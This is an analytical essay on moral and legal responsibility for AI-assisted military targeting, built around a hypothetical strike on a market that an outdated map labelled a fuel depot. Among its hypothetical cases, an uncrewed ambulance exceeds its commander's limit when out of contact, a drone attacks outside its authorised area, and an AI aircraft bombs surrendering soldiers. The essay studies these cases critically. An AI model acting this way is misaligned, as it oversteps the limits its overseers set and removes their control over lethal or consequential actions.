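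The term comes from an earlier paper by Devitt (2023), who meant something more specific by it. According to Hepworth and colleagues, she proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients state what care they want if they can no longer speak for themselves. Each directive would set out well-bounded actions that a system may take across a range of scenarios. An investigator could then check what the system did against a list of authorised actions, whereas under mission command they would have to work out whether it fitted somebody's intent.

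Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with an invented story about an uncrewed vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander chooses a partly covered one, puts concealment ahead of speed, and orders the vehicle to report with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust slows the vehicle, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and is within its authority. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report but has no signal, and takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the message part-way through and approves.

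For Hepworth and colleagues, this is mission command working as it should. The choice is reasonable for a casualty who needs surgery, and the ambulance's safe default is to keep going, since stopping to wait for a signal could kill him. But the commander had not said what to do if communications failed, so the vehicle relaxed the limit by itself. One element Human Rights Watch wants to keep in the treaty draft would forbid this in a lethal weapon by allowing only a human to change the mission's parameters. The strike equivalent would be a drone that loses its link, finds a launcher just outside its authorised area, and attacks because its commander would probably have agreed, when the safe default is to hold fire.

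The story can't show that machines are ready for this, because Hepworth and colleagues wrote the vehicle to understand its orders. They still use the story to upgrade an earlier assessment of which principles of mission command apply to machines. They acknowledge that the vehicle is fictional and that real systems would need the commander's intent in a form a machine can act on. Writing the intent in that form would be hard even for the mission in the story. The three aims in "Save the life, stay hidden and avoid delay" conflict as soon as a tree falls across the road, and whoever ranks them is exercising judgement.

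The order of events matters most to an investigator. The commander's "detour approved" arrived after the vehicle had begun the detour, so a log that kept only the approval would make the detour look like the commander's decision. The log therefore needs to include the original limit, the time the vehicle exceeded it, the time the message got through and the time of the reply.

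## Why a place in the cycle does not identify who is morally responsible

An investigator can learn from an accurate log who approved a strike, when, and what was on the screen. But the log does not establish that the person at "decide" is morally responsible for what followed, or that nobody is responsible if a machine was at "decide". A decision cycle records the order of events and who or what performed each function, but moral responsibility depends mainly on things that the cycle leaves out.

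In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely, and have suitable alternatives to choose from. He gives the example of a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician made the decisions, but we would not hold him responsible for the loss, because he could neither see the hole properly nor react in time.

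To be morally responsible, people also need a fair chance to use their alternatives. A clerk who would lose her job for refusing an order has an alternative, but most of us would blame her less for obeying than someone who could have refused without penalty. Blame also depends on people's roles. If a swimmer drowns unnoticed while a lifeguard and a sunbather sit reading side by side, we blame the lifeguard and not the sunbather, although both could have looked up.

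One person's moral responsibility does not reduce another's. If two people push a car off a cliff together, neither is only half to blame, so an investigator who finds one responsible person has no reason to stop looking for others. Criminal law, command responsibility and the responsibility of states have their own tests, which may lead to different conclusions.

### A strike based on an outdated map

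Suppose the nomination cell's software nominates a building on the edge of a town as an army fuel depot. It was one until eight months ago, when the army left and traders turned it into a covered market. The software's map is 14 months old and still labels the building a depot. A reviewer with 4 minutes for a check that should take 12 sees vans and fuel drums in the footage and approves the target. The crew fires, and 11 civilians die.

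The software calculated its score in two steps. The images alone gave odds of 2 to 1, or 67 per cent, that the building was a depot. The map label multiplied those odds by 7, making them 14 to 1, or 93 per cent. The software nominates anything above 90 per cent. The reviewer's screen displayed the label and the score. The date of the map was on a second screen, which she did not open.

At least five people could have prevented the strike, even though a simple OODA loop places the reviewer at "decide" and so seems to settle who is responsible.

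The reviewer could have opened the second screen. She could also have left the target in the queue, since at level 5 nothing happens until somebody approves. How much we blame her depends on facts that do not appear in any diagram of the cell and would not change the log or the 4 minutes. If a colleague had told her that morning that the maps were out of date, she was reckless. If nobody had told her, and the commander had ordered reviewers to clear the queue every hour, she made a mistake that many people in her position would have made.

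The commander isn't at any stage of the cycle and appears only at the edge of the map, as the person who set the staffing. He accepted 60 nominations an hour with four reviewers, when proper checks would have needed 12 reviewers or a limit of 20 nominations an hour. He had never heard of the market, but his officers had told him that the reviewers were rushing, so he knew that people were approving strikes they had not properly checked. He is responsible for taking that risk, though his superiors bear much of the blame if they set the rate and refused him more staff.

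A staff officer had set the threshold at 90 per cent. With a threshold of 95, the software would not have nominated the building, so his choice could have prevented the strike, just as the reviewer's could. But he is harder to blame, because he had given reasons for the figure and relied on a test report that found the scores accurate. He had no way of knowing that the testers had used up-to-date maps. A threshold of 95 would have saved the market only by luck. If the label had multiplied the odds by 10 instead of 7, the score would have been just over 95 and the software would still have nominated the building.

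The developer knew that the software gave old and new map labels the same weight. She wrote this in the manual and assumed that reviewers would check the dates. If she had let labels more than a year old only double the odds, the score would have been 80 per cent and the building would never have reached a reviewer. She could also have displayed the date beside the label. She foresaw this kind of error and had months to deal with it, but relied on a note in the manual that was unlikely to help a reviewer who had 4 minutes.

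A patrol had reported the depot's closure seven months before the strike, but the report was still in the map office's backlog. The map keeper bears some responsibility, because his job was to keep the map current. However, he thought that units used the map to plan routes, for which it hardly matters whether a building holds fuel or vegetables. Nobody had told him that targeting software now used it too. Whoever connected the software to the map is a sixth person to identify. As at Minab, somebody had recorded the change, but the people preparing the strike never learned of it.

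### The case for a responsibility gap

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. Taken literally, that definition would include an avalanche. The cases that worry people are harms for which someone seems answerable, although no person meets the conditions for responsibility.

Matthias introduced the term for machines that keep learning while in use. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes what it will do. An operator who follows the manual can predict the machine's behaviour and so takes on responsibility for it. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps changing.

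One of his examples is a lift that learns an office building's traffic patterns and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually settle at their best average, but could not have predicted this failure. The failure is also not a defect in the usual sense, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

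The developer's rule about map labels was fixed, so this argument doesn't apply to the cell as described. But suppose the software retrains itself every night on the reviewers' decisions. Hurried reviewers tend to approve buildings that already have a military label, so the software learns to give labels more weight, and over two months the multiplier rises from 2 to 7. Nobody chose or knew about the new value, but somebody decided to let the software learn from approvals that no one had checked. That person could have foreseen that the software would copy the reviewers' mistakes, though not that it would lead to a strike on this market.

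Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers a far more independent machine, an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for its own reasons, without any error in its targeting or orders. Sparrow asks whom we should try for the war crime.

The programmers may have warned the buyers that this could happen, and the more a machine learns and chooses for itself, the less its makers can predict or control it. The commander accepted a risk, like an artillery officer who knows some shells will land off target. But shells don't choose their targets, and Sparrow thinks that at some point it becomes unfair to blame an officer for a machine's choices. That leaves the machine, which we could not punish unless it could suffer in a way we found morally compelling. He compares such machines to child soldiers, whose commanders don't fully control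 them but who aren't mature enough to be responsible for what they do.

Sparrow sees this as a reason not to use such weapons at all. He thinks the least we owe our enemies is that someone can be held responsible for their deaths, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. An army that blames the commander anyway meets this obligation, but it treats the commander unjustly.

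The argument weakens as the machine becomes less independent, and the nomination software has no reasons of its own. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 resemble other long-range weapons that may go astray. But he adds that a version of the problem remains when a human makes the final decision. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe, and asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong.

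The reviewer was in much the same position. The captain of the *Vincennes* was too, in a way, because he relied on a false altitude from his own crew. But we can ask a crew member to explain the mistake, and blame them if the explanation is poor, whereas with the software we have to find the people behind it.

### Denying the gap

Himmelreich (2019) rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and argues that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. A hypothetical calculation for the nomination cell supports this argument. Suppose one nomination in ten is wrong. At 60 nominations an hour, reviewers have 4 minutes for each and catch half of the errors, so 3 wrong targets reach the crew every hour. At 20 an hour, they have 12 minutes for a full check and catch 95 per cent, so only one wrong target reaches the crew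 every ten hours. The commander largely determines the number of wrong targets by setting the rate, even though he can't tell which buildings they will be.

Matthias had already dismissed evidence of this kind. He writes that even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, errors can still happen, so the figure doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility. He is right that a statistic doesn't make the commander responsible for choosing the market. But we blame drunk drivers for the risk they take without asking whether they could have predicted whom they would hit, and the commander's risk was large and easy to reduce. Himmelreich's conclusion therefore seems right for a commander who knows figures like these, but less convincing for one whose staff have assured him that the software is almost never wrong.

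Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by placing the problem of responsibility within the military chain of command. This works for the reviewer, the staff officer and the commander, whose duties to one another are already fairly clear. It helps less with a developer who works for a company or a map keeper in another agency, because the commander can't give either of them orders. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and argues that Sparrow's case rests on an incoherent assumption and that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

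The philosophers Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs also doubt the responsibility gap. Tigard argues that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Königs asks those who believe in such gaps to say more precisely when they arise, and why a harm for which nobody is to blame should worry us so much.

Königs's second challenge is a good one, because societies already live with such harms. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, we blame no one and spread the cost through taxes and insurance. The families of the market traders could receive compensation and a full account of how the strike happened even if no one had done anything wrong. They would still lack a person who can answer for the decision to put those lives at risk, which Sparrow thinks we owe them. Whether that is a serious loss or an ordinary feature of accidents probably depends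 on how often it happens, because a force that repeatedly killed people through nobody's fault would have little claim to call the deaths accidents.

Software might also make it easier to find the people at fault. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Honolulu, argues that the records AI systems keep can make a decision easier to trace than one people make under stress, and so give investigators evidence against a commander rather than excuse the commander. For the market strike, such a record could reveal the multiplier of 7 within minutes. But it would omit the patrol's report, which never reached the software, and the commander's conversations about rushed reviewers.

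### The nearest human takes the blame

After a disaster, people usually find somebody to blame, but it may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, and other people go on believing that the technology is sound.

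Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The operators could not read the water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. It later emerged that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

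Her second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the wings lost lift. The nose was soon so high that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor on other aircraft, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

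Elish finds part of the explanation in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed. The same could happen in the nomination cell. If the software passed an acceptance test that never covered old maps, then on paper only the reviewer failed. A spokesman could truthfully say that a trained officer had examined and approved the target.

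The human operator is not always blamed for an accident. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests two reasons. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault, and patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong. Neither reason applies to the reviewer, because news of a bombed market would spread within hours and she had the footage in front of her.

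Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability. A few famous accidents also can't show how common the pattern is, although the US Navy's first report on the USS *John S. McCain*, which blamed the crew, seems to fit it. She says plainly that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island led to the accident and made it worse, so she doesn't claim that operators are innocent. An investigator who has read her work could easily overcorrect and excuse a reviewer who had been warned about old maps and approved the target anyway.

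### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that being in the loop is not enough for control. They start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, for instance, has chosen to rely on chance and can't blame the coin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to processes that run partly through machines, and propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

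- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system can understand what it is able to do and what effects it may have. The same person can also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects.

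Tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. One program seemed to have learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The nomination software had a similar defect. When the building stopped being a depot, its classification stayed the same because the old label outweighed the new evidence. A tester could have discovered this by taking 100 known buildings, changing their map labels but not their images, and counting how many classifications changed.

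The idea of tracing comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but we trace responsibility back to the earlier decision to drink. With a complex system, someone other than the operator may have made the earlier decision.

One person must meet both parts of the tracing condition at the same time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone means well. The programmers know the machine's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, because they expect commanders to make the moral decisions. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine.

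The market strike comes close to this. The developer knew that old labels kept their full weight and left the reviewers to check the dates. The commander accepted responsibility for the cell's strikes but believed the software had a current map. Under the tracing condition, there could be a responsibility gap here even though humans approved the target and fired the weapon. Such a gap can arise without a learning machine, and an hour's briefing might close it. After that briefing, the commander would be easier to blame for the strike, but he could also have prevented it, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that prevention is part of the purpose of tracing.

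They also give operators a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, as pilots should check an aircraft before flying it. Designers have a duty not to make that check unduly difficult. By this standard, the reviewer should have asked on her first day where the labels came from, and the developer should not have put the labels' dates on a second screen.

People can accept the two conditions for meaningful control and still disagree about whose reasons a system should respond to, and how reliably. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, so meaningful control doesn't make an attack right, though it does make him clearly culpable.

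The tracing condition, as worded, also concerns a person's understanding more than their authority. A junior tester might understand the fault with the map labels and feel responsible for it, yet have no power to stop the software's release. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven evidently want someone who can act, since they write of people "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent harm. An investigator should therefore ask separately whether the person had the authority to act.

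### Agency distributed across people and machines

These accounts mostly treat the software as something that people use. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, thinks this misses how people and machines affect each other's actions. She takes agency to be the capacity to make choices and act, and argues that when people and machines work together it is "distributed", arising from their interaction rather than from either alone. Practices range from those that leave more room for human agency to those that leave more for the machine's.

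The self-retraining version of the nomination software illustrates her point. Reviewers approved labelled buildings quickly, the software learned from their approvals and nominated more of them, and the reviewers became used to seeing and approving them. We can't sensibly ask whether the reviewers or the software came to favour old labels, because each influenced the other. An investigator who examined only the code or only the reviewers would miss this mutual influence.

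Bode argues that people will probably keep treating the human in the loop as the main moral decision-maker even when that person has little real agency, so the reviewer remains exposed to blame. Like DiNapoli, she objects that loop language neglects earlier work such as data preparation, which is where the market strike went wrong.

Responsibility isn't necessarily distributed in the same way as agency. Heavy rain and a negligent engineer may both contribute to the collapse of a dam, but only the engineer can be ashamed of it. Bode doesn't suggest otherwise. She notes that people design AI systems and build their own values into them, and that legal institutions need human beings to address. But her vocabulary is easy to misuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people expect an account when something goes wrong, and that complexity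 makes it harder to say who is responsible. "The agency was distributed" would be a poor account to give the families, and it would make it easier for all five people involved to avoid responsibility.

She advises armed forces to map where people and machines interact, and then judge where they can accept more machine agency. Like Wood and colleagues, she suggests that such agency may be less of a problem in data processing than in nominating targets. But the market became a target because of an old label on a map.

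### Whom to question, and about what

A map of the cycle and its inputs can't establish who is to blame, but it gives an investigator a list of people to question. The table shows what the investigator might ask about the market strike.

| Person | What could they have known? | What could they have changed? | What else affects their responsibility? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer | The map's date, and any warnings about old labels | She could have rejected the target or left it in the queue | Whether reviewers got into trouble for leaving targets in the queue |
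| Commander | That checks were rushed, and what the manual said about labels | The rate, the staffing and any order to clear the queue | Whether he had asked for more reviewers, and who refused |
| Staff officer who set the threshold | Which maps the testers had used | The threshold, or a rule requiring an extra check on old labels | Whether he had the authority and expertise to choose the figure |
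| Developer | How often old labels were wrong, and how long reviewers had | The weight of old labels, and where the screen displayed their dates | Whether her employer had rejected a safer design |
| Map keeper | The patrol's report, and who was using the map | The order of the backlog, or a warning to users that the map was old | Whose job it was to tell him about the targeting software |

The questions should be about what people knew and could do before the strike. Afterwards everyone knows about the market, so it is easy to believe that the reviewer should have known too. One way to guard against this is to ask what a careful person in the same job would have done with the same information, orders and time. If a careful reviewer would also have approved the target, replacing this reviewer will not prevent the next mistake.

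The answers may show that several people were at fault, or that no one was. They will also change what people can say in their own defence later. Suppose the strike was in March and the investigator tells the commander in April that old labels keep their full weight. If the cell bombs another building in May because of an old label, the commander can no longer say he didn't know, even if the staff, the software and the diagram are all unchanged.

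## What the law asks that the cycle does not record

What the commander knew also matters in law. Different branches of law assess his knowledge in different ways, but none of their tests depends on which stage of a decision cycle he occupied. Four legal tests could apply to the strike on the market, which a reviewer approved because an outdated map labelled the building a fuel depot.

| Legal test | Stages it reaches | What a log of the cycle may omit |
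| --- | --- | --- |
| Precautions in attack | Everything from planning to impact | What else people could feasibly have checked |
| War crimes | Any stage in which the accused took part | What the accused intended and knew |
| Command responsibility | Sometimes none, since a superior may not appear in the cycle | What the superior knew or should have known, and did about it |
| State responsibility | Any stage that the state's forces carried out | Whether the strike broke one of the state's obligations |

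### Those who plan as well as those who decide

The main rules on precautions are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Several of the article's duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also refrain from an attack that can be expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage. A further duty, to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, isn't limited to planners and deciders.

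In a simple OODA loop, only the reviewer decides, but the commander who accepted 60 nominations an hour and settled how the cell would check them was also planning attacks. The staff officer who chose the confidence threshold probably was too. The firing crew come under the duty to cancel, so they must stop if they see stalls and shoppers as they aim, even though a reviewer has approved the target. It is harder to argue that the developer planned this attack, because she wrote her code long before anyone had it in mind.

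Governments have not always agreed on which ranks have these duties. Switzerland originally accepted them only for commanders at battalion level or above, a reservation it withdrew in 2005. Under that reservation, a junior reviewer who approves 15 targets an hour would have had no duty to verify them.

"Feasible" roughly means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including the military ones. The reviewer could have opened the second screen in seconds, so it was feasible for her to check the map's date. She could not have done the rest of a 12-minute check in 4 minutes. But the commander could have cut the rate to 20 nominations an hour, which would have given the same four reviewers 12 minutes for each one. If we ask only what was feasible once the nomination reached the screen, the shortage of time excuses a lot. If we also ask what was feasible when people planned the cell's work,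 the commander needs a military reason for the rate he accepted. The words "plan or decide upon" support asking both questions.

The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions. DiNapoli uses a hypothetical attack to argue that complying with such rules isn't enough. In it, an autonomous Reaper drone follows a group of enemy fighters through a crowded street. It waits until they turn into a quieter street, then fires, killing them and several civilians. One block later, the group would have reached a clearing with no civilians.

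DiNapoli thinks the drone complied with the law, because the deaths may not have been excessive and waiting for the quieter street was a feasible precaution. That is probably too generous, because nothing in the story makes waiting one more block difficult or risky, so a lawyer could argue that the law required that wait too. A log of this attack would record a lawful target, an estimate of civilian harm and a shot, but it might not show that a safer shot was possible about a minute later.

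### What the accused intended and knew

Failing to take a precaution isn't automatically a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, prosecutors normally have to prove intent and knowledge. To convict someone of attacking a civilian building, they must show that the person meant to direct the attack at one. For the related crime of launching an attack that causes clearly excessive civilian harm, they must show that the person knew beforehand that it would cause such harm.

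The reviewer believed that she was approving an attack on an army fuel depot. If a court accepts this, she lacked the intent that the crime requires, however careless she was. If a colleague had instead shown her a photograph of the market that morning and she had recognised the building, the log would be identical, but she might be guilty of a war crime.

A reviewer who had heard that the maps were out of date and approved the target without checking falls between these two cases. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians. The Rome Statute's general rule is stricter. It requires awareness that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events, and most lawyers think awareness of a mere risk is not enough.

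The United States has not joined the Rome Statute, but national military law can punish carelessness that international criminal law does not. After the collision of the USS *John S. McCain*, DiNapoli recounts, the Navy charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer, who was responsible for training on the navigation system, with dereliction of duty. Neither charge required anyone to have intended a collision. But a law that punishes carelessness may still reach only the people nearest the accident. According to a press report that DiNapoli quotes, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the steering technology had faced any known consequences.

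### Superiors and states

A military commander can be guilty of war crimes in which he took no part. Under the Rome Statute, forces under his effective control must have committed a crime, and he must have failed to control them properly. He must also have known or been in a position where he should have known about the crime, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or have it punished. Other international courts have used a slightly narrower test of knowledge, asking whether the commander had information that put him on notice.

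The commander of the nomination cell had heard from his officers that the reviewers were rushing, but he can't be responsible for a subordinate's war crime if no subordinate committed one, and a reviewer who honestly mistook a market for a depot did not. The less his reviewers know about their targets, then, the harder it is to convict him for their actions. He could still face a charge of neglecting his duty under national military law. Command responsibility would fit much better if reviewers had knowingly approved civilian buildings and he had ignored complaints about it.

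A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. It is responsible if conduct attributable to it broke one of its international obligations, and the conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it. A claimant does not generally have to prove intent, though a particular obligation may require it. In the market case, a claimant could therefore rely on the old map, the patrol's unread report and the 4-minute checks together, without finding any one person who knew about all of them.

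This doesn't make a state liable for every mistaken strike. The duty to verify a target requires only feasible checks, and lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake violates the separate rule against attacking civilians. But a state will find it harder than the reviewer did to claim it didn't know about a report in its own files.

A state can also pay compensation without admitting that it broke the law. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, as part of a settlement that ended Iran's case at the International Court of Justice. The United States did not accept legal liability, and the court never ruled on whether the *Vincennes* had acted lawfully.

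### What the Pentagon's directive covers

These legal tests apply whatever tools people use to choose a target, whereas the main US policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers only some tools. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Officials often say it requires a human in the loop, which Horowitz (2025) calls a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, and explains that its drafters left out "human in the loop" on purpose.

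It doesn't define that phrase as a number of people or seconds. Horowitz takes it to mean an informed human decision before the use of force, which may come well before the shot. A commander authorises the use of the Phalanx gun to protect a ship, and an operator switches it to automatic mode if there are too many incoming threats to handle by hand. He also imagines an AI-guided missile for places where communications don't work. A commander authorises the attack and an operator launches the missile, which then looks for a target by itself and can't be recalled.

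Horowitz thinks this missile differs from today's AIM-120 AMRAAM mainly in having a smarter seeker. That understates the difference if the AMRAAM's pilot has already picked out a particular aircraft and established that it is hostile, while the new missile's operator has judged only that whatever it finds will be a proper target. Horowitz does accept that software for recognising ships or aircraft is easier to trust than software for deciding whether a person is a combatant, and he expects an autonomous tank to need a lot of human oversight.

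The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon or regulate research or prototypes. Under its definitions, a weapon is autonomous if, once an operator switches it on, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or groups of targets that an operator has chosen. The directive's senior-level reviews don't apply to non-lethal systems or to those that defend ships and bases, so Phalanx doesn't need them.

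Decision-support software mostly falls outside the directive because it isn't a weapon. DiNapoli quotes exclusions for unarmed platforms and for autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". He gives the example of three technologies that the US military tested together in 2020. TITAN combined data from many sources, Prometheus used those data to recognise threats and generate coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched each target with a weapon. He cites Michael Meier, a US Army expert on the law of war, who points out that none of the three is a weapon system, so the directive doesn't govern them. A commander could therefore receive a target, its location and a proposed weapon from software that the directive doesn't cover.

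The nomination software is in the same position. If engineers connected it to a gun and removed the reviewers and the crew, the directive would apply, even though the training data and the old map would be the same. DiNapoli adds that many such tools escape the legal reviews that some states, including the United States, carry out on new weapons. The force could therefore have set up the cell without either kind of review. Its people would still have had a legal duty to verify their targets, but no weapons official would have had to check whether the software helped them do so.

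The directive's future was uncertain in late 2026. In June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, and that period ended in early September, so anyone investigating a later strike should first check which edition applied. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, reports that the June memorandum also rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance. That guidance appears to include a 2024 White House framework, cited by DiNapoli, which barred agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from the President's nuclear decisions. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a separate document, contains a similar promise.

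The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 covers AI in target selection, but it isn't public. According to NDTV, the latest public edition dates from 2018. The new edition says that the speed of war may come to require "completely autonomous systems" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't supply them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, warns that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and thinks that the existing definitions need updating rather than replacing.

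### A test of meaningful human control

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to apply one standard to weapons and to the software that nominates their targets. He would treat human control as generally meaningful "if a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes", instead of asking whether a human is in, on or out of the loop.

How much a person has to understand about a system depends on their job. A soldier who fires a mortar doesn't need to know Newtonian physics, but an army would hesitate to issue a mortar that its designers didn't understand. Testing can provide some of this understanding even when nobody can trace a system's inner workings, much as Kepler described the motion of the planets decades before Newton explained it. DiNapoli describes an analyst who asks an AI platform for ten priority targets. However carefully she words her request, he thinks there is no meaningful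 control if the platform's developers don't know how it picks targets.

People can shape outcomes by designing and testing a system, by taking part in its operation, or by supervising it. In DiNapoli's scheme, less involvement in one of these requires more in another. He compares this to a father walking in the park with his own four-year-old and a neighbour's. The father trusts his own child to stop at the road because he has spent years teaching her, but he may have to take the other child's hand.

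The word "outcomes" refers to what the system does overall. Someone supervising a swarm of drones may be unable to follow each one, but can correct the swarm when reports show that some drones are acting against her intentions. DiNapoli compares her to a person making popcorn in a microwave, who can't control each kernel but can stop the machine when the popcorn starts to burn. The comparison works for errors that do little harm before someone notices them. If the first sign of an error is that a market has been bombed, the supervisor can only prevent further attacks.

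DiNapoli lists four earlier definitions of meaningful human control, three of which require some way to intervene in an attack or stop it. He drops that requirement because it conflicts with what states already do. At least 30 countries use defensive systems with some autonomy, and some of these systems act faster than a person could intervene.

It is hard to say whether the nomination cell passes his test. The developer understood how the software treated old map labels, and the commander could shape the results by changing the rate, but neither had both abilities. The cell may pass if the two together count as "a human". The trade-off between testing and supervision is also hard to apply. The cell's testers had used up-to-date maps, so more testing of the same kind would have seemed to justify less human review without revealing the fault.

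DiNapoli also answers writers who think human control will become impossible because machines handle more data than any person can assess. He replies that a conductor controls an orchestra without playing every instrument. This is a good reply to the claim that a controller must repeat all of the machine's work. But a conductor can hear a wrong note, whereas the reviewer's main screen gave her no sign that the map was old.

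### The case against a fixed standard

The US government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control". Horowitz explains that it implies a level of supervision that many precision-guided weapons don't meet, let alone unguided ones. This is a strong objection to any definition that requires a person to be able to stop every attack, but a weaker one to DiNapoli's test, which has no such requirement. DiNapoli argues that the United States already follows something close to his standard, since it wants machines to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and machines can do that only if people control them.

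A fixed rule could also be too strict for one system and too lax for another. Requiring a person to spend 12 minutes on every shot would make the C-RAM useless against mortar rounds, while the market strike would satisfy a rule that required only human approval. DiNapoli therefore regards his test's flexibility as a strength. He compares the test to the "reasonable person" in negligence law, and quotes the law professor Charlie Trumbull, who points out that the law of war already contains open-ended terms such as "all feasible precautions". States can clarify such terms through their conduct.

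The comparison with negligence also shows a weakness in the general test. Courts have worked out what the reasonable person standard requires by deciding many cases and publishing their reasons, but they see few targeting decisions, and the records are mostly secret. If practice settles what meaningful control requires, the armed forces that use these systems most will have a large say, and outsiders may not know what the practice is. Keeping the general test but attaching fixed minimums to each system could limit this problem. For the nomination cell, these minimums might include showing the map's date beside its label and capping nominations at the number that reviewers can properly check.

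### Human sign-off or a person who answers for errors

DiNapoli believes accountability follows naturally once a state has ensured meaningful control. In his example, a commander sends a drone to attack a man aged 30 to 40 wearing a blue hat within a small area, and the drone kills a civilian. If the area was full of men in blue hats, or the real target had no hat, responsibility lies mainly with the commander and the intelligence staff. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, responsibility may lie with the designers and testers. If the drone could never tell the two colours apart and the commander didn't know, responsibility may lie with whoever trained the operators.

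These are sensible places to begin an inquiry. But in each version somebody made a mistake and nobody intended to attack a civilian, so none of these people is likely to be guilty of a war crime. A person can owe an explanation, or deserve to lose their post, without meeting the test for criminal conviction.

Marra and McNeil suggest two ways of holding somebody accountable. The law could require a human to approve every use of force by a machine, or only particular decisions. Alternatively, it could let the machine make even the decision to kill, as long as a human is responsible for its errors. They think this would probably be the military commander, and perhaps the manufacturer. For the second option to work, a force would need to name the person before the system runs, or the argument about who is responsible for an error will start only after people have died.

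Sign-off records a name and a time, but the market strike had both. The reviewer's approval proves that she pressed the button, but it is little evidence of what she knew. The second option is more accurate in one respect, because it doesn't imply that anyone considered the particular target. It can also place responsibility on someone who controls the rate, the threshold and the software updates.

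But agreeing in writing to answer for the software's errors doesn't give a commander criminal intent. If a court convicted him of a war crime for an error he neither intended nor knew about, it would be punishing him for holding a post. Command responsibility doesn't solve the problem either. It requires a crime by a subordinate that the commander failed to prevent, and the software's error isn't a crime because software can't form criminal intent.

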